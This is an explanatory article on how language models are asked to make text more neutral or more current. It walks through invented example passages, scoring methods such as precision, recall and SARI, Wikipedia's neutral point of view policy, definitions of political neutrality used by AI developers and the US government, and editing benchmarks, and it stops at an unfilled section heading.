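# Do language models make text more neutral and more current when told to edit it?

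## What the two editing tasks are and how they can fail

Language models are programs that generate text after training on a very large body of writing. A large part of their everyday use is editing existing text, such as letters, reports and encyclopedia entries. Two editing tasks concern the substance of a text as well as its style. In neutralisation, the model edits a text to remove bias while keeping its factual content. In factual updating, the model edits a text so that it agrees with newer information. A model can fail at either task and still produce fluent text, which can make the failure hard to notice.

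The models people use for these edits are instruction-tuned. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified account of the two stages in which developers train them. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it, but the resulting predictor has few direct uses. In post-training, developers teach it to give good responses, for example by using queries paired with ideal answers or another model that grades each response. Instruction tuning is the part of post-training that trains the model on many tasks phrased as ordinary requests, so that a user can type "make this more neutral" without supplying worked examples. *CoEdIT* (2023) is an early instruction-tuned system specialised for editing tasks, including grammar correction, simplification, paraphrase and neutralisation.

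People often ask language models to change existing text. In the sample of ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified, about two-thirds of the writing requests asked the model to work on text that the user had supplied. That share includes translations and summaries, so editing in the narrow sense accounts for less. One reason for these requests is that people already write by revising. Dwivedi-Yu, Schick and colleagues (2024) point out in *EDITEVAL*, a benchmark for text improvement, that writing proceeds in small steps and that the need for a change may become apparent only once much of the text exists. Another reason is that editing gives people more control. In *PEER*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2022) proposed a model that plans an edit, makes it, explains it and repeats, partly because a person can step in between any two edits, which is hard to do when a model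 writes a whole document in a single pass. An edit also keeps most of the old text, along with whatever checking and argument went into it, and a reviewer can check only the changes.

Large reference works take a lot of work to keep current. *FRUIT* (Logan, Passos and colleagues, 2021) reported that about 120,000 volunteers were making 120 edits a minute to English Wikipedia, and that any one of those edits could make a statement in another article obsolete.

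*HyperEdit* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) defines editing as a function that takes an original text and an instruction and returns an edited text. The edited text must carry out the instruction faithfully and preserve everything the instruction does not touch. A model can meet either requirement while failing the other. For example, a model that returns the original unchanged preserves everything but does not carry out the instruction.

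### One passage, two edits

Here is an invented passage about an invented politician:

> Nora Pell is the deputy mayor of Carrowby. In 2021 she introduced a reckless plan to close Mill Street to cars. Within a year three shops on the street shut, and their owners blamed the closure. Pell has sat on the town council since 2015.

Suppose a user asks a model to make this neutral. The obvious edit removes one word:

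> Nora Pell is the deputy mayor of Carrowby. In 2021 she introduced a plan to close Mill Street to cars. Within a year three shops on the street shut, and their owners blamed the closure. Pell has sat on the town council since 2015.

Now suppose that the user starts again from the original, asks for an update, and attaches a newspaper report from May 2026. According to the report, Pell has just taken office as mayor and has given up her council seat to do so. Two sentences have to change:

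> Nora Pell is the mayor of Carrowby. In 2021 she introduced a reckless plan to close Mill Street to cars. Within a year three shops on the street shut, and their owners blamed the closure. Pell sat on the town council from 2015 to 2026.

The neutralised version still has the old job title, and the updated version still has "reckless". Neither is a mistake, because the user asked for only one change each time. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues show the same difference in a marked-up passage about Barack Obama. Neutralising the passage removes "rightly" from a clause about his winning the nomination, and updating it changes "the current President" to "the 44th President".

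Changing "the current President" to "the 44th President" also keeps the description from becoming stale content, meaning a statement that was true when someone wrote it and no longer is. The updated Pell passage will still go stale, because "Nora Pell is the mayor" will be false as soon as she leaves office. "Pell became mayor in May 2026" would stay true.

### Wording, selection and fact

The original passage has three separate faults, and they call for different repairs.

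"Reckless" is a fault of wording because it judges the plan in the writer's own voice. Fan, White and colleagues (2019), in *In Plain Sight*, a study of bias in news reporting, call bias in how a writer says something lexical bias. It typically does not depend on anything outside the sentence, and an editor can reduce it while keeping the meaning by deleting or replacing a charged word or by recasting a clause. An editor who has never heard of Carrowby can see that "reckless" is a judgement and remove it. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, chose biased language as their test of language models partly because correcting it requires no external information.

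Deleting "reckless" also removes the evidence that somebody thought the plan was reckless. It is often better to attribute the opinion ("the opposition leader called the plan reckless"), but the passage does not identify anyone who held it, so an editor working from the passage alone would have to invent the critic. Sentence structure can also slant a passage. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a speech that was well received but contained controversial claims. Readers can get a different impression from the same words depending on whether the applause or the claims are in the main clause. The paper also argues that some slant is visible only across several articles. If a writer attaches caveats to one party's plans and none to its rival's, each article may look defensible when read alone.

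The sentence about the shops is misleading because of what it leaves out. Suppose it is true and even in tone, but the town's retail survey for the same year records five new shops on Mill Street. A reader who learns only of the three closures will think that the plan emptied the street.

Fan and colleagues call this informational bias, which they define as tangential, speculative or background information that sways the reader's opinion of someone in the news. Whether information has this effect can depend heavily on context. In one article they examined, a remark that candidates were collecting supporters' email addresses made the candidates look opportunistic, but the same remark would be harmless in an article about campaign methods. *The Media Bias Taxonomy* (2023) uses different categories. It uses "selection bias" for the choice of which stories to publish, and "spin" for slanting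 the facts within a story, whether by leaving out information or by adding speculative or irrelevant information.

A reader cannot detect this fault from the passage alone, whatever it is called. *MABPD* (Joshi, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for detecting media bias, observes that recognizing omission bias requires knowing what is missing. Fan and colleagues' annotators therefore read three outlets' reports of the same event side by side. When they could not agree whether a detail was relevant background or a slanted aside, they checked the other two reports and treated its presence there as a sign that it belonged.

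A model could avoid this problem by deleting the sentence about the shops, but that might tilt the passage towards Pell even though the result would look neutral. If no new shops had opened, the closures would be among the most important things to know about the plan. Without the survey, the editor cannot tell whether any had. Even with the survey, the editor must decide how much space to give the closures and the openings. Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy (NPOV) requires articles to represent the significant published views fairly, in proportion and without endorsing any. Under its due weight rule, each view gets space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources.

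The job title is a factual error, not a bias. "Nora Pell is the deputy mayor" favours nobody, but it is no longer true. Bias, as Joshi and colleagues put it, concerns how a writer frames information, and a sentence can be slanted even when every fact in it is accurate. A neutral sentence can also be false. If the passage had wrongly dated Pell's plan to 2012, removing the adjective from that sentence would make it neutral but leave the date wrong. The date would not be outdated, because it would have been wrong from the start. A model can therefore make a text more neutral without making it more accurate, and an evaluation that measures only tone will miss the difference.

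Nothing in the passage shows that the title is out of date. A model might have learned the current title from its training data, but that data includes nothing written after a cutoff date. *AntiLeakBench* (2024) builds test questions from facts that changed after the cutoff, such as a footballer's move to a new club, so that a model cannot have memorised the answers. Training data that ends in 2025 describes Pell only as deputy mayor.

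The new information must therefore come from documents that the user attaches or from a web search that the model runs. *EDITEVAL* gives each test item a field for reference documents, which is empty for every task except updating. When the newspaper report and the model's memory differ on who the mayor is, the model has to follow the report, as Logan and colleagues stress, while leaving alone whatever the report does not contradict.

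### How to judge an edit

The usual yardstick is a reference edit, that is, a human editor's version of the same text. Two numbers describe how closely a model's edit matches it. Precision is the share of the model's changes that the reference edit also made. In plain terms, did the model change only what needed changing? Recall is the share of the reference edit's changes that the model also made, or whether the model caught everything that the human editor caught. Ashkinaze and colleagues calculate both from the words that each editor removed, ignoring very common words such as "the". If A is the set of words that the model removed and B the set that the human removed, then

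precision = |A ∩ B| / |A| and recall = |A ∩ B| / |B|

where |A ∩ B| is the number of words that both removed.

Take the neutralising edit above, which deletes "reckless", as the reference edit. Suppose that a model instead rewrites the two middle sentences like this:

> In 2021 she proposed closing Mill Street to vehicles. Within a year three businesses on the street shut, and their owners attributed this to the street closure.

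The model removed "reckless", so its recall is 100%. But it also removed "introduced", "cars", "shops" and "blamed". Only one of its five removals matches the reference, so its precision is 20%. An update can have the opposite problem. If a model corrects Pell's job title but misses her council seat, it makes one of the two changes in the reference edit and no others, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 50%.

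If the score compared whole texts, a program that returned the original unchanged would look almost perfect, because the passage is 45 words long and its neutral version 44. Zeng and colleagues avoid this by comparing only the edited stretches. They find the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's new wording and the reference's. They divide its length by the length of the model's new wording to get precision, and by the length of the reference's to get recall. Their count covers inserted and replacement words, so a pure deletion, such as removing "reckless", contributes nothing to it. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' count of removals, that deletion is the whole edit.

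Automatic scoring mostly measures overlap with the reference text, so a good edit can score very low, as *XATU* (2023), another editing benchmark, warns. For example, a model that had the retail survey and added the five new shops would improve the passage, but it would lose marks if the human editor had changed only the adjective.

Still, low precision is often a sign of over-editing, which means making changes that the instruction did not call for. Some of these changes are harmless, such as whether Pell "introduced" or "proposed" a plan. But "vehicles" includes buses and delivery vans as well as cars, so changing "cars" to "vehicles" makes Pell's plan sound more drastic than it was.

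The wider ban on vehicles is also unsupported content, meaning a statement in the edited text that neither the original nor the supplied sources back up. Unsupported content may still be true. If the model had described Pell as "a former teacher", that might well be right, but nobody could confirm it from the original or the sources. Over-editing and unsupported content can overlap, but a model can also make many needless changes without adding a new claim, or make a single requested change that has no support. Radwan, ElKady and colleagues (2026) therefore score needless rewriting and fabricated content separately in *UnBias-Plus*. Their tool marks biased phrases, explains them and offers neutral replacements. They recommend it as an assistant to a human reviewer, not as a final authority on neutrality.

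The reviewer verifies the edit by checking that the source contains the claim and that the source deserves trust. If the newspaper had reported only that Pell was expected to become mayor, the edited sentence would go beyond its source. If the claim came from one of Pell's campaign leaflets, the source might match the sentence word for word and still be unreliable. Schick and colleagues designed *PEER* to point to the documents behind an edit, which helps with the first check. The second check requires some knowledge of who publishes what in Carrowby.

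Any edit of this kind can be judged on whether it makes the text less biased and whether it makes the text less out of date without adding errors. Both tests compare the edited text with the original, so an edit can be an improvement even if many problems remain. It can also make the text worse while making it read better. A reader can judge the tone from the edited passage alone, but needs the original, the newspaper report and the retail survey to judge the rest.

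## Wikipedia's neutrality policy and the difficulty of defining neutrality

Most tests of neutralisation compare a model's edit with one that a Wikipedia editor made, so they judge neutrality by Wikipedia's standard. Wikipedia sets out that standard in its neutral point of view (NPOV) policy, which is one of its three core content policies, along with verifiability and a ban on original research. Editors cannot waive the NPOV policy, even by consensus.

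The policy lists five principles. The first is to avoid stating opinions as facts. An article can report that a named person described genocide as the epitome of evil, but should not call genocide evil in its own voice. The second is to avoid stating seriously contested assertions as facts. If reliable sources contradict each other, an editor should present each assertion as somebody's view. The third is to avoid stating facts as opinions. An article should state that the sky is blue without attributing the statement to someone, because attribution would make it look disputed. The fourth is to prefer nonjudgmental language. Editors should take care even with a mild word like "claimed", which can suggest that the speaker is not credible. The fifth is to indicate how prominent the opposing views are.

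In the passage about Nora Pell, the invented deputy mayor, "reckless" breaks both the rule on opinions and the rule on judgmental language. "Many people thought the plan reckless" would not satisfy the policy either, because a reader could ask which people and how many. The policy recommends naming a critic or replacing the judgement with the facts behind it. It also discourages deleting sourced material only because it seems biased. Editors should first try to reword it or balance it with other sources. An editor following this advice would keep the sentence about the three closed shops and look for a source like the retail survey.

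### Due weight and false balance

An article can give a view too much weight through length, depth of detail, placement, images and the juxtaposition of statements. Editors judge a view's weight by its prominence in reliable sources, not by how many Wikipedia editors or members of the public hold it. The policy paraphrases a rule of thumb that Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, posted to a mailing list in 2003. If a majority holds a view, an editor should easily find it in standard reference works. If a significant minority holds it, an editor should easily be able to name prominent adherents. The view of an extremely small minority does not belong in Wikipedia, except perhaps in a side article, even if it is true and provable. An article with due weight is therefore only as accurate as the published sources.

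False balance is the error of presenting views with unequal support as equals. The policy's example is a sentence that says Simon Wiesenthal described the Holocaust as a programme of extermination and David Irving disputes this. The sentence has no loaded words and attributes each position to a named person, but a reader unfamiliar with the subject could not tell that an overwhelming majority shares Wiesenthal's position and only a tiny minority shares Irving's.

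Nobody can decide due weight from the text alone. An editor needs to know which sources exist, which are reliable and how they divide between views, and a passage pasted into a chatbot doesn't include that information. A passage that gives two views a paragraph each is balanced if the literature splits evenly and unbalanced if it splits nineteen to one. Ashkinaze and colleagues gave models the policy's own text but did not test whether the models weighted views in proportion to the sources.

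### Neutrality as a process

Editors who have all the sources can still disagree about what is neutral. *Good Faith Collaboration*, a study of Wikipedia's culture (Reagle, 2010), describes a long-running dispute over the "Evolution" article, in which critics of evolution kept trying to add their objections. Defining neutrality does not settle how much of the article those objections should get, because the definitions are circular. If "neutral" means unbiased, and "unbiased" means fair, someone still has to define "fair".

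Reagle finds that Wikipedians see neutrality more as an open-minded stance and a way to deal with conflicting views than as an end result. In earlier work that Ashkinaze and colleagues quote, he called it a process. Wales has described NPOV as a "social concept of co-operation" that lets people write together without first agreeing on what truth is.

The process can take a long time. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite Swarts's 2009 count of edits to the article on "clean coal technology". Over three years the article contained 39 distinct facts, and editors produced 142 different rewrites of them, or between three and four per fact on average. Some of those rewrites may have been ordinary polishing. Still, a test that uses one editor's change as its reference edit includes only one step in such a sequence, and the next editor may have changed the sentence again.

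A neutral article can also become outdated. In 2000, while defending the bias policy of Nupedia, Wikipedia's predecessor, Wales conceded that an encyclopedia of mainstream thought will sometimes be wrong, because what all the top scholars believe today may look quaint in fifty years. When the sources change and the article does not, it no longer gives views their due weight. Making such an article neutral would also require updating it.

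### One sentence under four definitions

Here is a more hostile sentence about the same invented town:

> The reckless closure of Mill Street drove three shops out of business.

Suppose twelve reliable sources discuss why the shops shut. Nine, including a county audit and the regional newspaper, give rising rents as the cause. The other three agree with the shops' owners, who blame the closure.

On the simplest definition, neutral writing is writing without loaded words:

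> The closure of Mill Street caused three shops to shut.

The sentence has a calm tone, but it states as fact an explanation that most of the sources do not support. It may even persuade more readers than the original did, because readers could at least tell from "reckless" that the writer had an opinion.

Another definition gives each side equal space:

> Some sources blame the closure of Mill Street for the loss of three shops. Others blame a rise in rents.

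With sources that divide nine to three, this is false balance. Space in proportion to sources, which is the NPOV rule, leads to something like this:

> Three shops on Mill Street shut within a year of the street's closure to cars. A county audit found that rising rents were the cause, and the regional newspaper came to the same conclusion. The shops' owners blamed the street's closure.

Finally, neutral writing might be writing that readers on both sides accept. The original statement of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy took this approach. It aimed to present ideas so that supporters and opponents could both agree, while conceding that some ideologues would never accept anything but a forceful statement of their own view. Pell's supporters and the shopkeepers could probably both live with this:

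> Three shops on Mill Street shut in the year after it closed to cars. Residents disagree about the reason.

They can both accept it because it leaves out what the audit found.

All four edits remove "reckless" but otherwise differ. The equal and proportional versions would match only if the sources divided evenly. The proportional and mutually acceptable versions conflict whenever many readers reject what most reliable sources report. The definitions also require different information. An editor must know the opposing view to give it equal space, the sources to give it proportionate space, and the readers to predict what they will accept. A bare request to "make this neutral" provides none of this information, so it is enough only for removing loaded words.

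Wikipedia's editors had an argument of this kind in November 2025 over the opening sentence of the article "Gaza genocide". As Wilmot (2026) recounts in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, the sentence described the genocide in Wikipedia's own voice, as Israel's intentional and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people in Gaza. Wales, who has no more editorial authority than any other volunteer, suggested saying instead that governments, NGOs and legal bodies "have described or rejected the characterization" of Israel's actions as genocide. Like the sentence about disagreeing residents, his wording reports a dispute without indicating how the sources are divided. Editors who had spent a long time weighing the evidence were angry, and one told him to "show your homework".

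Both camps could appeal to the NPOV policy. The article should not state the characterisation as fact if reliable sources seriously contest it, but if they do not, attributing it would present a fact as an opinion. The answer depends on an assessment of the sources, and the editors were asking Wales to show that assessment.

### How AI developers and the US government define neutrality

AI companies have had to choose definitions of their own in order to test their models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. A grading model scores each answer from 0 to 1 and looks for five faults:

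- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to engage without a valid reason

The highest scores among OpenAI's older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the then-current GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

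Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines neutrality as symmetry. The test pairs requests from opposite political sides, such as requests about the Democratic and Republican approaches to healthcare, and a grading model checks whether the two responses have similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Across 1,350 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The test separately measures how often responses acknowledge the opposing view. Opus 4.1 did so most often, but only in 46% of its responses. A model can therefore score well for even-handedness by writing two equally one-sided essays. That is reasonable when two users each ask for an essay, but an encyclopedia article has to contain both sides.

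Symmetry can also conflict with due weight. If one side of an empirical question has much better evidence, a model that makes both cases look equally strong creates false balance. Anthropic also asks for factual accuracy, and for multiple perspectives where consensus is lacking, but the even-handedness score does not measure whether a text covers views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources.

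In both tests, the main grader was one of the company's own models. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5, and the two agreed on 92% of even-handedness judgements, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. High agreement shows that the models apply the rubric consistently, but the rubric's definition could still be wrong. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition and that very different measures might give different results.

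The US government has defined neutrality for the language models it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, allows federal agencies to procure only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that a model does not manipulate its responses in favour of "ideological dogmas", and the order's one example is diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

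The order therefore permits some slant if the developer is open about it, and vendors can comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The order also settles in advance some questions that editors applying due weight would answer from the sources. It describes DEI in AI as including the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. An editor who followed NPOV would discuss systemic racism in an article on housing as prominently as reliable sources do. An agency could read that discussion as dogma or as an accurate report of the research.

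Agencies have since had to turn the principles into contracts. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, guidance that Hickok (2026) criticised for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, drafted a contract clause, and Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of it, including the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA made some of the changes that industry groups had requested and set the new language to take effect on 19 October 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

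### Is full neutrality impossible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no definition will produce a fully neutral model. They take neutrality to mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others, but the idea itself rests on values such as tolerance and civility, so it already favours some viewpoints. Moving to the centre does not help, because moderate views are a political position too. Silence implicitly favours whichever side is stronger. It is also impossible to confirm that a statement is neutral, since its consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully know the speaker's intentions. The problem of knowing intentions applies to the US order, which depends partly on what developers "intentionally encode". There are also technical obstacles, because people with biases produce and select the training data, and a model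 that was neutral on average could still give a slanted answer on a particular occasion.

Fisher and colleagues still think developers should try to approximate neutrality, which the philosopher Joseph Raz held can be a matter of degree. They propose eight ways to do so. A model can refuse a question, give a related answer that avoids the point, set out all the reasonable views, or label its answer as slanted. A developer can make a system treat all users alike, make it mirror each user's politics, or publish its biases. The eighth option is to give people a choice of many systems with different biases. Each option has drawbacks. For example, refusal may keep people from learning their rights, and setting out every view can make weak ones look respectable.

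The impossibility argument is persuasive about perfect neutrality, but an editor rarely needs perfection. Deleting "reckless" improved the Mill Street sentence under all four definitions, and we can see that without first finding a perfectly neutral version. The problem of intentions and consequences also matters less under NPOV, because an editor can compare a text with its sources without knowing either. Fisher and colleagues similarly grant that a limited form of neutrality, concerning how people justify political principles, may be possible for those who accept the values behind it. The value behind NPOV is deference to reliable published sources, so anyone who distrusts those sources will see a slant in the result.

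A bigger problem with the idea of approximation is that it implies a single target, when some of the eight methods conflict. A system cannot give everyone the same answer and also mirror each user's politics. Fisher and colleagues count refusal as a way of being neutral, while OpenAI counts an unjustified refusal as bias.

The same paper's experiment illustrates the difficulty, because the researchers had to choose a desired kind of response for each type of question before checking what four main models did. On political opinion questions, GPT-4o set out several views 99.3% of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21% of its responses. These models are now old, but the results show that models can differ in how well they meet one chosen definition, though not whether that definition was right. GPT-4o labelled all the responses, including its own, and a human check of a small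 sample found 75% agreement.

Readers' opinions are another measure of neutrality. Harrison (2025) reports on a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in language models. Prompting could move many of the models to a more neutral stance that more users trusted. By this measure, a simple instruction can make a model more neutral. This is also the measure by which "Residents disagree about the reason" does well.

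### Does Wikipedia itself lean left?

A model that learns neutrality from Wikipedia's editors may also learn any slant in their articles. Critics have long accused the site of favouring the left, and the owners of Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, promote it as a less biased alternative. In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2024) tried to measure the slant. Rozado collected 1,628 political terms, mostly the names of public figures and institutions, and found the paragraphs that mentioned them in a 2022 copy of English Wikipedia. For each term, gpt-3.5-turbo labelled the sentiment of up to about 200 mentions as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). Rozado then compared the average scores for left-leaning and right-leaning terms.

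Wikipedia articles tended to mention right-of-centre figures more negatively than left-of-centre ones, a tendency Rozado calls mild to moderate. It appeared for US presidents, Supreme Court justices, members of Congress, governors and journalists, and for Western prime ministers, but there was no meaningful gap for British members of parliament or US think tanks. Rozado took most of the terms from existing lists, which limited the scope for cherry-picking, and a second sample of mentions gave similar results.

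The gap is evidence about tone, but weaker evidence that Wikipedia breaks its policy. NPOV requires articles to reflect reliable sources, and Rozado did not compare the articles with their sources. If newspapers and scholars wrote more critically about one party's politicians, whether from bias or because of what those politicians did, an article that reflected them accurately would be more critical too. Rozado does answer a different objection, that conservatives might express more negative emotion, which articles then report. He replies that other studies dispute this premise, and that he told the model to label how the text treated a person, not what the person said.

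Another weakness is that the labelling model may itself be biased. Rozado also examined OpenAI's embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers based on how people use them, and found that their political associations partly matched Wikipedia's. He concludes that Wikipedia's slant may be spreading into AI systems. But if OpenAI's models share those associations, gpt-3.5-turbo may have rated the same sentence more negatively when it contained a Republican's name. Hiding the names before labelling would test this.

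Other evidence is mixed. Rozado cites a 2012 study of more than 20,000 articles on US politics, which found that they used phrases favoured by congressional Democrats, such as "estate tax", more often than Republican ones, such as "death tax". The same researchers got similar results in 2018. He also cites reports of bias against left-of-centre politicians. *Ideological bias on Wikipedia*, the encyclopedia's own article on the dispute, partly defends it by saying that articles edited by many people with opposing views are at least as neutral as comparable sources, while those with few or like-minded editors are more likely to reflect their editors' bias. This fits Reagle's view that neutrality comes out of argument. It also means that a reference edit from a busy article may be a better standard than one from an article that hardly anyone watches.

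Even if Rozado is right, the slant would not bias every reference edit. His averages could come mostly from which facts the articles include, and deleting a charged adjective makes a sentence more neutral in tone whatever the rest of the article contains. But editors could introduce a slant through what they choose to correct. If they removed praise of conservatives more readily than praise of liberals, each edit would look reasonable by itself, but a model trained on them would learn the pattern. Precision and recall would not reveal it, because the model's edits would match the reference edits. A better check would be to give the model pairs of sentences that differ only in the politician's party and compare what it removes.

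## The editing benchmarks: what a high neutrality score measures

To score neutralisation automatically, researchers need thousands of biased sentences that somebody has already made neutral. The usual source is the Wiki Neutrality Corpus (WNC), which Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues introduced in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019). A high score on it means a model makes much the same changes as Wikipedia's editors did. For some newer systems, researchers instead report how far an edit lowers the bias score that an automatic detector gives the text.

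### Building the corpus

Wikipedia keeps its past revisions, and editors often leave a comment to explain a change. Pryzant and colleagues collected 423,823 revisions from 2004 to 2019 in which the editor gave a reason related to NPOV. They discarded revisions that changed more than one sentence, more than half of the words, or fewer than four characters. They also discarded revisions that corrected spelling or grammar, added references or links, or changed tables or punctuation. This left 181,496 pairs of sentences, each with the text before and after the edit.

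These filters remove noise, but they also remove most attempts to give views their due weight, because fixing a one-sided article often requires adding a source or rewriting several sentences. In the Mill Street example, the corpus could include the edit that deletes "reckless" but not the one that adds the retail survey. A model can therefore do very well on the WNC without being good at selecting facts.

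Pryzant and colleagues labelled a random sample of 500 pairs by hand and found three kinds of bias:

- Framing bias (57.7% of the sample) is the use of subjective words linked to a point of view. In a sentence about a video game, one editor changed "pilfered from" to "based on".
- Epistemological bias (25.0%) makes a claim seem more or less believable, often by presupposing something. One editor changed "revealing a vast world conspiracy" to "alleging" one.
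- Demographic bias (11.7%) presupposes something about a gender, race or other group. "A lead programmer usually spends his career" assumes that programmers are men, so an editor put the sentence in the plural.

The remaining 5.6% were noise.

The right epistemological edit can depend on the facts. If the conspiracy were real and well documented, "alleging" would present a fact as an opinion, which NPOV also forbids. Pryzant and colleagues suggest adding fact-checking to future systems so they could detect when a presupposition is true.

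### The first neutralisers

Pryzant and colleagues built two systems around BERT, an early language model. Their "modular" system estimates the probability that each word is biased, then passes those estimates to a second network that rewrites the sentence. Their "concurrent" system does everything in one step. They trained and tested both only on pairs from the corpus in which the editor had changed or deleted a single word. These pairs make up less than a third of the corpus and are probably among its simplest cases.

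The main score was exact match, the share of sentences in which the system's version was identical to the editor's. The modular system scored 45.8% and the concurrent one 44.9%. A much simpler program that only deleted the word most likely to be biased scored 38.2%, which means that much of the task is finding the biased word.

People often fail to identify the word that a Wikipedia editor changed. When Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky tested untrained workers in 2013, the workers picked the right word only 37% of the time. Pryzant and colleagues' crowdworkers picked it 54% of the time, and the team's best detector 76%. Random guessing would succeed about 4% of the time, since the sentences average 26 words.

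Pryzant and colleagues attribute the low human scores to the difficulty of the task, noting that new Wikipedia editors make relatively few neutralising edits. But the only correct answer was the word one editor had changed. If a sentence contained two loaded words and the editor fixed one, a worker who picked the other would be marked wrong. The detector had also seen more than 50,000 examples of what Wikipedia editors change. Its lead over the workers shows that it had learned those editors' habits, but is weaker evidence that it recognised bias better.

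Pryzant and colleagues also asked people to compare the original and edited sentences without knowing which was which. On a scale from −2 to 2, where lower means less biased, the modular system's edits averaged −0.47 and the Wikipedia editors' averaged −0.55. The system's average was close to the editors' even though it had reproduced fewer than half of their edits.

An analysis of 50 mismatches helps to explain this. In 42% of them, the system made a different change from the editor's, and 80% of those changes were still valid neutralisations. About 40% of the supposed errors were acceptable, including a few cases where the reference edit was faulty. If that share held across the whole test, the modular system's success rate would be about two-thirds instead of 46%. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but exact match clearly understated how well the system did.

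### Learning to follow editing instructions

Pryzant and colleagues' systems could only neutralise text. Schick and colleagues trained PEER to make many kinds of edit, using Wikipedia editors' comments in place of instructions. Each training example contained a passage, the comment, up to three relevant documents and the passage after the edit. They trained it on about five million edits, leaving out edits by bots, edits that were later reverted, and all pages that appeared in their tests.

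Comments on edits are often vague or missing, so the PEER researchers trained another version of the model to write an explanation of a given edit. They generated several explanations for each edit and kept the one that best predicted the real edit. Training PEER with these explanations as instructions raised its average score across six editing tasks from 42.0 to 43.6, but its neutralisation score barely changed.

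*CoEdIT* took existing pairs of original and edited text for several tasks and added a written instruction to each, such as "Write in a more neutral way". The instructions were worded in different ways so that the model would not depend on one phrase. The resulting dataset had about 82,000 examples, including about 11,000 from the WNC. The largest *CoEdIT* model matched the Wikipedia editor's version exactly on 51.4% of the neutralisation test, more than Pryzant and colleagues' specialist system did.

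### How SARI scores an edit

Besides exact match, these papers report a score called SARI, which gives partial credit. Xu and colleagues introduced it in 2016 to evaluate text simplification. It compares three texts: the original, the model's edit and the reference edit. As Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues define it for *EDITEVAL*, it is the average of three scores, for adding, keeping and deleting words:

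SARI = 100 × [F(add) + F(keep) + F(delete)] / 3

Each F combines the precision (p) and recall (r) for that one operation. The calculation covers single words and runs of two, three and four consecutive words, and averages the results. *Unsupervised Sentence Simplification via Dependency Parsing* (2022) writes this out as

F = the average of 2pr / (p + r) over runs of n = 1, 2, 3 and 4 words

In the invented sentence "Pell admitted the plan was costly", the verb "admitted" presupposes that the plan was costly and hints that Pell had been hiding it. Suppose the reference edit is "Pell said the plan was costly" and a model writes "Pell called the plan costly". The model's edit is sound because it attributes the judgement to Pell and drops the presupposition.

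The model kept four single words ("Pell", "the", "plan" and "costly"), and the reference also kept all four, so precision is 4/4. The reference kept five words, so recall is 4/5, and F is 0.89. Of the three two-word runs that the reference kept, the model kept only "the plan", which gives an F of 0.50. The model kept no runs of three or four words from the original, so those two values are 0. The average of the four values, which is the score for keeping, is 0.35.

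The model deleted "admitted" and "was", while the reference deleted only "admitted". Precision is 1/2 and recall is 1, so F is 0.67 for single words. Runs of two and three words also give 0.67, and runs of four words give 0.80, so the average score for deleting is 0.70. The score for adding is 0, because the model added "called" and the reference added "said". SARI is therefore 100 × (0 + 0.35 + 0.70) / 3, or 35.

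The same calculation for other possible edits gives these scores:

| Edited sentence | Add | Keep | Delete | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pell said the plan was costly (reference) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pell stated the plan was costly | 0 | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Pell confessed the plan was costly | 0 | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| Pell called the plan costly | 0 | 35 | 70 | 35 |
| Pell admitted the plan was costly (no change) | 0 | 71 | 0 | 24 |

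"Confessed" is less neutral than the original "admitted", yet it scores the same as "stated" and almost twice as much as "called". SARI measures whether the edit removed the right word and whether the replacement matches the one in the reference, but not what the replacement means.

More references would help, because "stated" or "called" might match one of them. *EDITEVAL*'s two simplification datasets have eight and ten reference edits per sentence, but its neutralisation and updating datasets have only one.

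A program that changes nothing also gets a fairly high SARI score when the reference changes little. Copying scores 31.9 on the WNC, close to the maximum of 33.3 possible from keeping words alone. *GRS* (2022), a paper on simplification, reports only 12.2 for copying on a dataset in which the references differ greatly from the originals. Cutting the last 20% of every sentence also gets high SARI scores, so *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* (2023) uses it as a baseline. *EASSE* (2019), which presents the software that *EDITEVAL* uses to calculate SARI, cites evidence that the score correlates with human judgements of simplicity, but a simpler sentence may be just as biased.

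### What *EDITEVAL* found

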